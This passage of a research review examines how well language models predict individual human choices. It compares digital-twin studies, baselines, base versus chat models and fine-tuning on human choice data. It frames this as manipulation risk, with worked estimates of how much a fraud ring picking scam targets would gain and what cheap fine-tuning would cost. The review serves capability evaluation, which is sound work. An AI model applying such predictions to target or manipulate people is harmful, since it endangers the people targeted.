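Across the three questions, the forecast has a correlation of 0.99 with both Maria's ratings and Tom's, because nearly everybody prefers pizza to dental surgery. But the forecast is the same for both people, so it has no correlation with how their ratings differ.

The questions differed too. The General Social Survey asks about religion, race relations, gender roles and public policy, and someone who talks about their life for two hours is likely to touch on some of these. Peng and colleagues point out that readers cannot judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the transcripts aren't public. Park and colleagues did not tailor the interviews to the survey, however, since they used a script that sociologists had written for another project. Even so, it is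 easier to predict Maria's view on abortion after hearing about her church than to predict how she will react to something new.

Dividing a forecaster's accuracy by people's own consistency can also make a poor forecaster look good. Toubia and colleagues' digital twins were about 72 percent accurate on the repeated questions, which is 88 percent of the participants' own retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test, the twins reached 89.0 percent of retest accuracy, but predicting the average answer to each question for everyone reached 92.6 percent.

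### Choices in designing a test

An evaluator first has to choose what behavior the model should predict. Survey answers are easy to collect but don't commit the respondent to anything. Choices in a laboratory can have money at stake. Real acts, such as paying a stranger or quitting a job, are closest to the harm and hardest to observe. Success at predicting one kind of behavior doesn't guarantee success at another, as the economic games in Park and colleagues' study show. Reliability also varies by topic within surveys. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated members of a Dutch household panel were more reliable on family, politics and religion than on questions about lived experience or how people assess themselves. It advises the most caution when predicting individuals. *Interview-Informed Generative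 Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026) used interviews with office workers about how they work to simulate their opinions of proposed AI products. The simulations matched the overall spread of opinions but not the opinions of the individual workers.

A test should give the model information about each person similar to what an attacker would have. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the most favorable result so far. It describes twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose this survey because its uneven mixture of questions resembles the customer records that companies accumulate. The open-weight model Qwen 3 was 65 to 66 percent accurate on 183 questions with no information about the person, 70.6 percent with basic demographics, and 76.2 percent with the person's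 answers to 728 more questions. When the model also reasoned before answering, the correlation across people rose to 0.590, three times the average that Peng and colleagues found.

All three models in that study were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so a more powerful model doesn't explain the better result. The questions probably explain much of it. Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly divided the panel's questions into those that described a person and those that tested the twin, so both sets covered the same topics, including work, income, housing and migration. Many of the answers are facts about someone's circumstances, and one such fact can often be inferred from another. A person's employment history is much more useful for predicting their pension than for predicting whether they would forgive a friend. The format of the records also mattered, since every model was more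 accurate with the original questions and answers than with a written summary of the person.

A baseline shows how much of a score the model could have earned without knowing the person. The simplest option is to run the same model without the personal information, as Peng and colleagues did. Giving everyone the item mean is a tougher standard. Ahn and colleagues applied it to four data sets, in each case using the predictions or the trained model that the original researchers had released:

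| Test | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variation in deviations captured by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, repeated questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

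The item mean did better every time. The comparison may be unfair, since nobody knows the average answer to a question until people have answered it. Jia and colleagues left a similar baseline out of their comparison for this reason. An attacker with a new scam doesn't have those answers either, and might find a language model useful just for estimating the average. But that would make the model useful for forecasting averages, not individuals.

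Older software is another useful baseline because an attacker could use it instead of a language model. *Can you out-predict the AI?* is an interactive summary of a Serbian experiment in which 1,511 people reacted to 56 social media posts and 27 language models predicted their reactions from survey profiles. The best model was right 67 percent of the time, while a simple classifier that counts words in the profile and the post was right 69 percent. The classifier also beat the best language model, GPT-5.2, at predicting whether a specific person would like a specific post that the classifier had not seen. The language models did beat a baseline that used only demographics.

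The measure should also remove differences that come from the test itself. In many experiments, people see different versions of a question. If a twin sees the same version as its human counterpart, both answers may shift in the same direction, which creates a correlation even if the model has no information about the person. This is why Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.080 for a model given no personal information. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) subtracted each version's average before computing the correlation. Across 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, the median correlation was then only 0.028.

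One of those experiments tested framing, where people choose differently depending on whether a description of the same outcomes emphasizes gains or losses. The twins reproduced the average effect well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 among the humans, but the correlation between the twins and their own humans was 0.003. A model can therefore predict which wording works better without being able to predict who will respond above or below the average. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.260, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong.

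Shuffling predictions among participants is a simple check on any such measure. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with the predictions for Peng and colleagues' studies. The share of variation captured fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent, so the twins' predictions did contain some information about individuals, though not much.

Measuring the ceiling requires people to answer the same questions again after a delay. If the delay is too short, they may remember their answers and appear more consistent than they are. If it's too long, they may have changed. The ceiling also has to be on the same scale as the score. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had a retest accuracy of about 82 percent and a ceiling of 61.2 percent on deviations, but only the second figure is relevant to a score based on deviations.

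What counts as noise depends on what the forecaster knows. Ahn and colleagues assume that no forecaster can predict the part of an answer that changes between occasions, which is reasonable for a twin built from old survey records. But if Maria answered differently in April because she had just lost her job, someone who read her messages that morning might have predicted the change. The ceiling would then be too low for an attacker in constant touch with her.

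### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A model whose training data described an experiment may recall the result instead of predicting it, even if the data didn't include any participant's answers. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected, in a classic published version of the experiment but not in a new version. On questions with correct answers, the twins also tended to be right when the real people were wrong, because the model could not keep its own knowledge out of its answers.

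A model trained directly on human answers can be much worse at predicting individual differences in new studies than in those it was trained on. In one of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, a fine-tuned model captured 7.57 percent of the variation in people's deviations from the average in studies from its training data, but only 0.73 percent in new studies.

Publishing a data set makes it less useful for testing later models. Twin-2K-500 and its answers have been public since 2025, and Peng and colleagues have released their data too. A model trained in late 2026 could have both in its training data. An evaluator can reduce this risk by writing new questions, as Peng and colleagues did, and by keeping some of the answers private. Asking the same participants new questions is especially valuable, because the evaluator then has both a long record of each person and answers that cannot have been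 in the training data.

### Whether stronger models do better

A better model might predict people more accurately from the same records, but the gains so far have been modest. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better than GPT-4.1. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) compares several ways of building twins from Twin-2K-500. No method that read a person's full record beat giving that record to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, in both rounds of data.

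Wang and colleagues also ran a test that should favor the models, because knowing someone's party helps predict their answers. In the survey they used, 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. GPT-5.4 estimated the average gaps between the parties with an error of 23.3 points, compared with 44.8 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. But its correlation with individual answers was 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older model. Across two generations of Qwen models, the error on averages also fell, but the correlation fell too, from 0.195 to 0.187.

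Stronger models than GPT-5.4 have since come out, and they may do better, especially at finding the few relevant lines in a long record. The ridge regression shows that there is more to find in these records. But given Wang and colleagues' comparison, we shouldn't assume that a model that knows more about people in general will know much more about each person.

### How predictable lives are

Long before digital twins, social scientists tested how well anyone could predict what would happen to particular people. The largest attempt was the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth, most of them born to unmarried parents. The organizers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's life up to age 9. The teams predicted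 six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

Predicting the average for every family scored 0, and a perfect forecast scored 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the most complicated machine learning models.

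Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts had failed. They concluded in 2024 that such outcomes are likely to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large data sets, partly because they depend on events that happen after the records end. More detailed records can still help. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a neural network on the health, work and income records of millions of Danes, treating each life as a sequence of events, as a language model treats a text. They reported in 2023 that it predicted who would die within four years better than existing methods did.

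These results weaken claims that someone with enough data could foresee a person's whole life. They are less relevant to manipulation. A teenager's grades depend on six years of illnesses, teachers, friends and luck, whereas a fraudster needs to predict only how Maria will answer a message tomorrow. Much less can happen in a day to change her answer, and the fraudster can influence it by choosing what the message says.

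### What someone with a person's records might know

The survey results show that a chat model given a long description of a person generally can't predict much about how that person will answer an unfamiliar question. Someone who buys a marketing profile of Maria and asks a chatbot whether she would fall for a new kind of scam should expect little more than a guess based on people like her.

Maria's purchase records or messages could be much more useful, because they may contain her earlier answers to nearly the same question. In Twin-2K-500, one earlier answer captured 58 percent of the person-by-item signal, compared with 10 percent for the twin, which was given hundreds of answers to other questions. A shop that has recorded Maria buying the same coffee at six different prices has six such answers, and a relative who has her replies to earlier requests for money also has some. Predicting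 Maria may then not require a language model, because the best forecast may be that she will do what she did last time.

Personal writing is less useful for prediction when the question is far removed from it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently lower the error compared with having no posts, and adding more text didn't reliably help. The models also did worse on people with unusually high or low scores, often giving them answers near the middle. That would seriously hinder an attacker looking for unusually trusting people. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were old by late 2026, and predicting questionnaire answers from Facebook posts is quite different from predicting a person's next reply from their last thousand.

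Predictions weak enough to disappoint a researcher who wants to replace survey participants could still help a criminal choose targets. By calling at random, the fraud ring that can call 500 of 10,000 people would reach 5 of the 100 potential victims. Suppose that susceptibility and the model's predictions of it both follow bell curves, and that the victims are the 100 most susceptible people. With a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found, calling the 500 people with the highest predictions would reach about 13 victims, more than double the number reached at random. With a correlation of 0.59, the best that Kinzinger and Hartmann found, it would reach about 46. Neither study measured susceptibility to scams, so these figures apply only if predictions of it would be as accurate.

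A direct test would use real message histories, with the consent of the people involved. The evaluator could hide each person's most recent replies and have the model predict them from the earlier messages. The evaluator would then check whether these predictions are more accurate than the reply most people would give, the reply that person usually gives, and the model's predictions shuffled among participants. A model that beat all three would be using information about the person to do more than repeat their habits.

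## Comparing a base model with its chat version on the same human choices

Nearly all the digital twins in these studies ran on chat models, and post-training may have distorted what their base models had learned about how people behave.

Researchers can check this by giving a base model and the chat model made from it the same record of a person's choices, then comparing the probabilities they assign to the next choice. Two large studies did this in the spring of 2026. Base models predicted better in most comparisons in both studies, but their advantage was small in one and often large in the other. Chat models were better at predicting some kinds of choices.

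### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues asked on social media for transcripts of behavioral experiments. The resulting collection, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, including gambles, memory tests, economic games and a task in which people tried to spot phishing emails. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, from the instructions to the last response. For testing, the researchers set aside 10 percent of the participants in each data set, up to 100 people.

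The researchers compared base models with post-trained versions from three open-weight families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, by the negative log-likelihood each assigned to the participants' responses. To put different experiments on one scale, they calculated an effect size for each, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two models' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

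The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had an average effect of 0.11. The average effect was 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training to process images.

These effects are very small, given that psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 "small". If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen score from the base model would beat a randomly chosen score from the instruction-tuned version about 53 percent of the time.

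One version can win nearly every comparison even when d is tiny. A runner who finishes every course ten seconds ahead of a rival wins every race, but d will be close to zero if the courses take anywhere from ten minutes to an hour. Similarly, some responses are much harder than others for any model to predict, and this variation is far larger than the difference between the two versions. The best model overall, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average score of 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of 21 percent, though many tasks allow more than two responses.

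The gap varied by type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives averages from the study's figures: 0.18 for experiments on how people process language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from human writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. The gap was smallest in economic games, which are probably the closest of these to what a manipulator would want to predict.

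The gap between base and chat models was larger in newer models. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept improving over these generations, so the chat models could also have improved, but more slowly. Four generations from one developer are weak evidence about future models, but they give no reason to expect the gap to close by itself.

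### Whether chat models are merely too sure of themselves

Chat models tend to put most of their probability on one answer, while people vary. This alone could raise the models' negative log-likelihood. Suppose people reject an offer 55 percent of the time. A base model that gives rejection a 55 percent probability has an expected negative log-likelihood of 0.69. A chat model that gives it a 90 percent probability has one of 1.09, which is much worse. Yet if only each model's most likely answer were scored, both would be right 55 percent of the time.

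Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's most probable answer matched the participant's, using the experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models did worse on this measure too. Excessive confidence can't be the whole explanation, because post-training also changed which answers the models rated most probable.

Prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Binz and colleagues left these markers out of their main comparison because the chat models did better without them, especially those in the Qwen3 family.

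### Describing the participant

Psych-201 also includes information about many participants, which allowed a large test of persona prompts. Before each transcript, Binz and colleagues inserted a short made-up interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus any available clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers.

It made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that participant's responses. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 (slightly worse predictions) in a small Llama chat model to d = 0.02 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. It also helped little in experiments on child and adolescent development, where age is known to affect behavior.

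This result covers a narrower case than most digital-twin studies. By the tenth trial of an experiment, the transcript shows nine of the participant's choices. Someone's age may help predict whether they will gamble, but it helps less after they have gambled nine times in a row. A digital twin usually has to answer without data on how the person has done the same task, and a description could still be useful there. But for an attacker who can watch Maria make similar choices, the result suggests that buying her demographic profile would add little.

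### Bargaining, persuasion and repeated games

Shapira and colleagues found much larger differences. They compared 120 pairs of base and chat models from 23 families, with sizes from 0.1 to 72 billion parameters, on 10,050 human decisions:

- 1,788 decisions to accept or reject a proposed division of money.
- 3,180 decisions about whether to buy a product. A seller, who profits from every sale whatever the product's quality, sends the buyer a message in each of 20 rounds.
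- 1,182 decisions in price negotiations, where people could accept, reject or trade with somebody else.
- 3,900 decisions in two games played for 10 rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In the other, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

All the human participants played against language models. The researchers who collected the data didn't tell them this in the first three kinds of game, but the instructions for the repeated games said the opponent might be artificial.

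Each prompt ended with an unfinished line of computer-readable data that contained the label "decision" but not the answer. The probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers were its forecast. Shapira and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its forecasts and what people did, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

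| Game | Comparisons won by base and chat models | First round only | Second round onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Price negotiation | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Repeated games | 81 to 13 | | |
| Total | 213 to 22 | | |

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons. The researchers dropped 245 of them, either because one of the models put too little probability on the decision words or because both models had correlations below 0.3. This selection didn't create the base models' lead, since they also won 380 to 100 across all 480 comparisons. But the 120 pairs aren't independent tests. For example, 32 are Qwen models, and some base models share a chat version.

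The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the number of wins. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with people's decisions was typically 0.36 higher than the chat model's in the bargaining game and 0.43 higher in price negotiations. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation in the bargaining game was 0.39 for the base version and −0.27 for the chat version. An evaluator who tested only the chat version would conclude that it couldn't predict whether people accept offers, even though the base version could do so moderately well.

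In the bargaining game, the chat version of Llama 3 70B's predictions had a correlation of −0.36 with people's decisions, so it tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people were about to refuse. Someone who checked its forecasts against a few hundred real decisions could reverse them and get a correlation of 0.36, about the same as the base model's 0.35. The chat model's poor score in this game therefore doesn't show that post-training erased the information needed to predict these decisions.

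The repeated games had a much smaller gap, 0.11 among the larger models. Psych-201 includes repeated two-player games from the same original study, and economic games had the smallest gap there as well. So the two projects' results may be more consistent than their headline numbers make them look. The largest gaps appeared in bargaining and price negotiation, where players could also exchange messages, though Shapira and colleagues did not test whether the messages caused the difference.

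### How the wording of the prompt affects the comparison

In the main comparison, the base models received plain text and the chat models received their usual markers. Shapira and colleagues checked whether this difference in format caused the result. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both versions received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat model's markers, which the base model had never learned to use. The format therefore explains some of the original ratio of 9.7 to 1, but not why the base models won.

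They also tried 14 other wordings of the prompt. Some told the model to play someone selfish, fair-minded or emotional. Another told it to predict what a participant had decided. A forum post responding to Binz and colleagues, *Should we train LLMs to be human*, had asked whether a model that doesn't behave like people might still understand how people behave. If so, asking it to predict another person's choice, instead of making the choice itself, should help. With that prompt, though, base models still won 105 to 3. Across the ten wordings that produced enough usable data, including the original, they won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. But the chat models still had to answer immediately, without first thinking about what the participant might do.

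Base models need a suitable prompt too. When the researchers replaced the unfinished line of data with a looser ending such as "Answer:", the total probability base models assigned to the decision words fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent. A document can continue in many ways after "Answer:". An evaluator who used an ordinary question might wrongly conclude that the base model couldn't predict human choices.

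### Choices that chat models predict better

In the first round, however, before the players had any history together, chat models won more comparisons than base models in all three kinds of game where Shapira and colleagues could compare them (see the table).

Chat models also predicted choices better than base models in games that people played only once. The test covered 2,416 simple games with about 93,000 human decisions, and the models predicted the share of people who chose each option. Chat models did better in 57 of the 71 valid comparisons and were ahead in all 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60 percent chance of $10 or an 80 percent chance of $7, chat models did better in 62 comparisons and base models in 28.

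Shapira and colleagues think that post-training pushes models toward how people are supposed to behave. In one-shot games, people often behave roughly that way. The choices game theory recommends had a correlation of 0.62 with what people chose. Chat models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.41 with those recommendations, compared with 0.28 for base models. In longer games, people hold grudges, return favors and bluff, so an idealized picture of them becomes less accurate.

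Another possible explanation is that textbooks cover one-shot games like these extensively, so a chat model may have learned the standard analysis especially well. The scoring could also contribute. In the one-shot games and lotteries, a model had to predict what share of people would choose an option, while in the longer games it had to predict a single person's decision. But chat models also did better in the first rounds of the longer games, which involved individual decisions, so the difference in scoring can't explain every reversal.

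The losses make it unlikely that post-training just damages a model's general ability to predict people, since a damaged model should do worse everywhere. They also make it risky for an evaluator to pick one version in advance, because Maria's response to a stranger's first message may resemble a one-shot game, while her response after three weeks of messages may resemble the later rounds.

### How rewards can distort a forecast

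Shapira and colleagues explain the shift with a standard result about training with rewards. Developers often reward a model for answers that human raters approve of, while penalizing it for moving too far from the model it was before. If this training works perfectly, the new probabilities are given by

π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Here x is a possible answer, π₀(x) is its probability before this training, π\*(x) is its probability afterward, and r(x) is its reward. β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the earlier model, so a smaller β allows a bigger change. ∝ means "proportional to". To make the probabilities add up to 1, you divide the right-hand side for each answer by the total over all answers.

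Suppose people accept a certain offer 45 percent of the time, and the base model predicts this exactly. Training then gives a reward of 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, with β = 0.5:

- Accept: 0.45 × exp(1/0.5) = 0.45 × 7.39 = 3.33
- Reject: 0.55 × exp(0/0.5) = 0.55 × 1 = 0.55

The total is 3.88, so the tuned model gives "accept" a probability of 3.33 ÷ 3.88, or about 0.86. People haven't changed and still accept 45 percent of the time. The expected negative log-likelihood of the two forecasts is

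- Before: −0.45 ln(0.45) − 0.55 ln(0.55) = 0.69
- After: −0.45 ln(0.858) − 0.55 ln(0.142) = 1.14

Tuning also changes the model's best guess from "reject", which is right 55 percent of the time, to "accept", which is right 45 percent of the time. Binz and colleagues found this pattern when they counted correct guesses, and more confidence in "reject" wouldn't produce it.

The same training can improve a forecast when people do what the raters approve of. If 90 percent of people accept and the base model gives "accept" a probability of only 0.45, its expected score is 0.78, where lower is better. After training, the score falls to 0.33. The same mechanism could therefore explain why chat models predict better than base models in some settings and worse in others.

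Developers rewarded these chat models for being good assistants, not for accepting offers in a bargaining game, so the example assumes that a preference for agreeable answers carries over into forecasts of what other people do. The formula also describes the ideal result of one post-training method, but developers usually combine several, including imitation of example answers. Shapira and colleagues did not measure the rewards, so their results are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

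Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested part of it more directly in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* They used the same formula to show that if a model already matches what people write, any reward that favors some of those answers over others will make the match worse. If the model doesn't match yet, a reward can improve the match, but will make it exact only if it happens to correct precisely the errors the model started with.

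Yuan and colleagues used collections of questions with several human-written answers each, along with other people's votes on those answers. They trained some copies of a model to imitate all the answers equally and others to give more weight to the popular ones. The copies trained on all answers equally were best at predicting new human answers. Giving more weight to unpopular answers also made predictions worse, and so did assigning the same unequal weights at random. When the researchers applied a standard method of preference training to models already trained to match human answers, it improved the models' fit to people's preferences but worsened their predictions of what people write.

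People wrote every answer in these experiments, so machine-written training data can't explain the loss. Although the experiments concern written answers rather than choices in games, they show that training a model to produce what people like can make it worse at predicting what people do.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models predicted people's answers better than base models overall. It tested how well 45 models predicted the share of a group that gave each answer, using 20 data sets on opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and risky choices. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting equal shares scores about 0. For example, if 70 percent of people choose A and 30 percent choose B, a prediction of 60 and 40 would score about 50 because it is half as far off as equal shares. A prediction of 90 and 10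 would score about 0.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best pure base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. In 13 comparisons between a base model and its chat version, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and base models did better on the most divisive questions.

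Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means people divide equally among the options. The two versions performed equally well at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

A statistical analysis split the overall effect of post-training into two parts. Chat models lost 1.74 points because they spread their predictions too little, but gained 6.46 points for other reasons, probably better instruction-following. The net gain was 4.72 points.

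Predicting what one person will do is most useful on divisive questions, where base models did better. If 98 percent of people refuse an offer, guessing that any one of them will refuse is nearly always right, but if half refuse, that guess is wrong half the time. But SimBench measures only how well a model predicts the share of people who give each answer, not who gives which answer.

Hu and colleagues also found that models had particular trouble with Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and belief in conspiracy theories. On these questions, even the best models often did worse than a prediction that equal shares of people would choose each answer. Post-training may discourage models from expressing such attitudes even when they are supposed to simulate someone who holds them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can predict gullible or ruthless people would need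 to test that directly, because a model could fail at this and still have a good average score.

### Two ways to get a probability from a chat model

The Qwen2.5-72B base model was the best model Binz and colleagues tested, but it scored only 13.3 in SimBench, where its chat version scored 27.6. The studies differ in their data and in how the researchers obtained the forecasts. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues read the base models' forecasts directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the chat models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%".

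When they instead read the chat models' forecasts from the probabilities of the answer letters, the score of every chat model they tried dropped sharply, in many cases to far below zero. Binz and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues used such probabilities for both the base and chat versions, so they may have underestimated what the chat models could have predicted if asked another way.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes a similar problem with factual questions. The average gap between how confident the model was and how often it was right was about 2 percentage points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 26 points for the chat version, mostly because the chat version was far too confident. If a chat model gives "accept" a probability of 99 percent, that figure may not be a useful estimate, even if the model has learned a lot about people.

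Overconfidence worsens negative log-likelihood more than it weakens a correlation, and it can't turn a positive correlation negative if the model still ranks the decisions in the right order. It is therefore a less likely explanation for the results from the bargaining games than for the average scores on Psych-201. But neither study compared its base models with chat models that wrote out percentages, which is how an ordinary user would get a forecast.

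Letting chat models think first might also help them. Binz and colleagues included models trained to reason, but measured the probability of the next response in the transcript without letting them reason first. Shapira and colleagues also took their forecasts before the model wrote anything. But in SimBench, extra thinking had little effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score went from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget, and OpenAI's o4-mini's went from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. SimBench tested these early-2025 models on predictions about groups, so the results don't show whether a late-2026 model would benefit from reasoning at length about one person's history.

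### Whether the advantage extends to individuals

Neither Binz and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues subtracted the item mean, so base models could have won most of these comparisons by better predicting how people behave in general. The bargaining results might come partly from something as simple as people rejecting stingy offers. A base model that predicted these rejections would beat a chat model that predicted agreeable behavior from everyone, even without using any information about a particular player.

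In round one, when the transcript contains none of the player's decisions, chat models do slightly better. From round two onward, the transcript includes those decisions, and base models do much better. This may be because base models make better use of what the individual player has done. But later rounds also show how the opponent has behaved, and most people might respond to that in the same way. For example, anyone who has just received three insulting offers is likely to reject a fourth.

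Swapping participants' histories would help separate these explanations. Many experiments in Psych-201 give the same problems to many people, so a researcher could take two participants who have answered the same 20 questions, exchange their earlier answers in the prompts, and measure how much worse each model becomes at predicting the next answer. The swap should make little difference if a model uses the earlier answers only to understand the task, but should worsen its predictions if it has learned about the individual. If predictions worsened more for base models than for chat models, that would be evidence that testing only chat models understates how well models can predict individuals.

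A better forecast of how most people respond to a fourth offer is still useful in a negotiation, so an attacker may not care whether the advantage comes from predicting the particular person. But the attacker might get the same forecast from experience or a simple statistical model, and neither study included those alternatives.

### The strongest closed models

All the models in the two spring studies were open-weight, because outsiders can't run the base versions of closed ones. An older study of a closed model family points the other way. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, by Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on grammar, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of everyday events, and concluded that human feedback had brought the model closer to people. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and post-training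 has changed a lot since then.

Tests of current closed models compare different chat models, not two versions of the same one. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could use some of a person's questionnaire answers or writing to predict withheld answers or personal characteristics. Across 29 topics, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were right 39.3 to 41.8 percent of the time, not counting 60 requests that GPT-6 Sol refused. A much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was right 38.2 percent of the time. Several generations of progress in coding and mathematics had evidently not produced a comparable lead in predicting individuals, at least on this test. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the models' success came from knowing the most common answer.

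The stronger models were much worse at reproducing the variety in people's answers. When Ye and colleagues had models simulate the participants in 15 social science experiments, all three stronger models exaggerated the effects more than the small Qwen model did. Their simulated participants were too similar to one another, and in one experiment gave identical answers within a condition. With so little variation within conditions, the differences between conditions looked huge.

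Ye and colleagues attribute this to post-training. They call the Qwen model their "base model", meaning the model before their own training on human behavior raised its accuracy on individuals to 50.4 percent. But it was probably already a chat model, since base models in the earlier Qwen3 generation have "Base" in their names. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what post-training does.

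*MIMESIS* (2026) tests how well models imitate real users in conversations with an assistant, which is closer to live interaction. Claude Opus 5 matched the users' behavior 80.6 percent of the time, averaged over five aspects of a conversation. It did well at portraying the kind of person it was supposed to be, but less well at matching users' pacing and how they give and request information. A model with only 9 billion parameters, trained for this purpose, reached 94.0 percent. So a leading chat model can be much worse at imitating people than the best available model, but the result doesn't show how well its base model would do.

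Companies that build closed models could find out whether post-training has made those models worse at predicting people by running the same transcripts through the base and chat versions. They already have both, and reading off the probabilities of the human choices requires no new training.

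## Testing versions fine-tuned on human choices

Someone with enough records of human choices can train a base or chat model to predict such choices directly, and the developer of an open-weight model can't prevent this. An evaluator who tests only the released versions would miss any predictive ability this training adds.

### What the training involves

Suppose a participant in an experiment plays two slot machines over and over. One training example is the transcript of the whole session, which might begin like this:

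> You can play machine F or machine J. You press F and win 4 points. You press J and win 9 points. You press J and win 2 points.

The model assigns a probability to every word of this text, but the training program calculates the negative log-likelihood only for the three letters that the participant pressed, because the participant didn't choose the instructions or the winnings. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower this score and repeats the process with more transcripts.

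Fine-tuning on human choices can teach a model what people usually do, such as switching machines after a bad result. It can also teach the model how to use one participant's history, such as a habit of staying with machine J whatever the result.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used this method to make Centaur, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They used low-rank adaptation, a common technique that left the model's 70 billion parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones.

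Much of what a language model does consists of multiplying a list of numbers, X, by a large table of parameters, W. Low-rank adaptation adds a correction to the result:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are much smaller tables that training adjusts, and α scales the correction. A W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers. In Centaur, L₁ has only 8 columns and L₂ only 8 rows, so together they would hold 128,000 numbers for a W of this size. Across the whole model, the new parameters came to 0.15 percent of the original parameter count.

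Training took about five days on a single A100, a data-center AI chip. At $2 an hour, renting one for that long would cost about $240. Preparing the data took much more work, because the researchers wrote up all 160 experiments as text by hand. An attacker would also need records of the kind of choice they want to predict, but a fraud ring that keeps notes on its calls already has some.

### Centaur on new people and new tasks

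Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10 percent of each experiment's participants they had kept out of the training data. They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101. They compared it with Llama 3.1 70B before the extra training and, where possible, with a model that psychologists had developed for that type of experiment. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, which can be compared within a row but not between rows, because some tasks are harder to predict than others.

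| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

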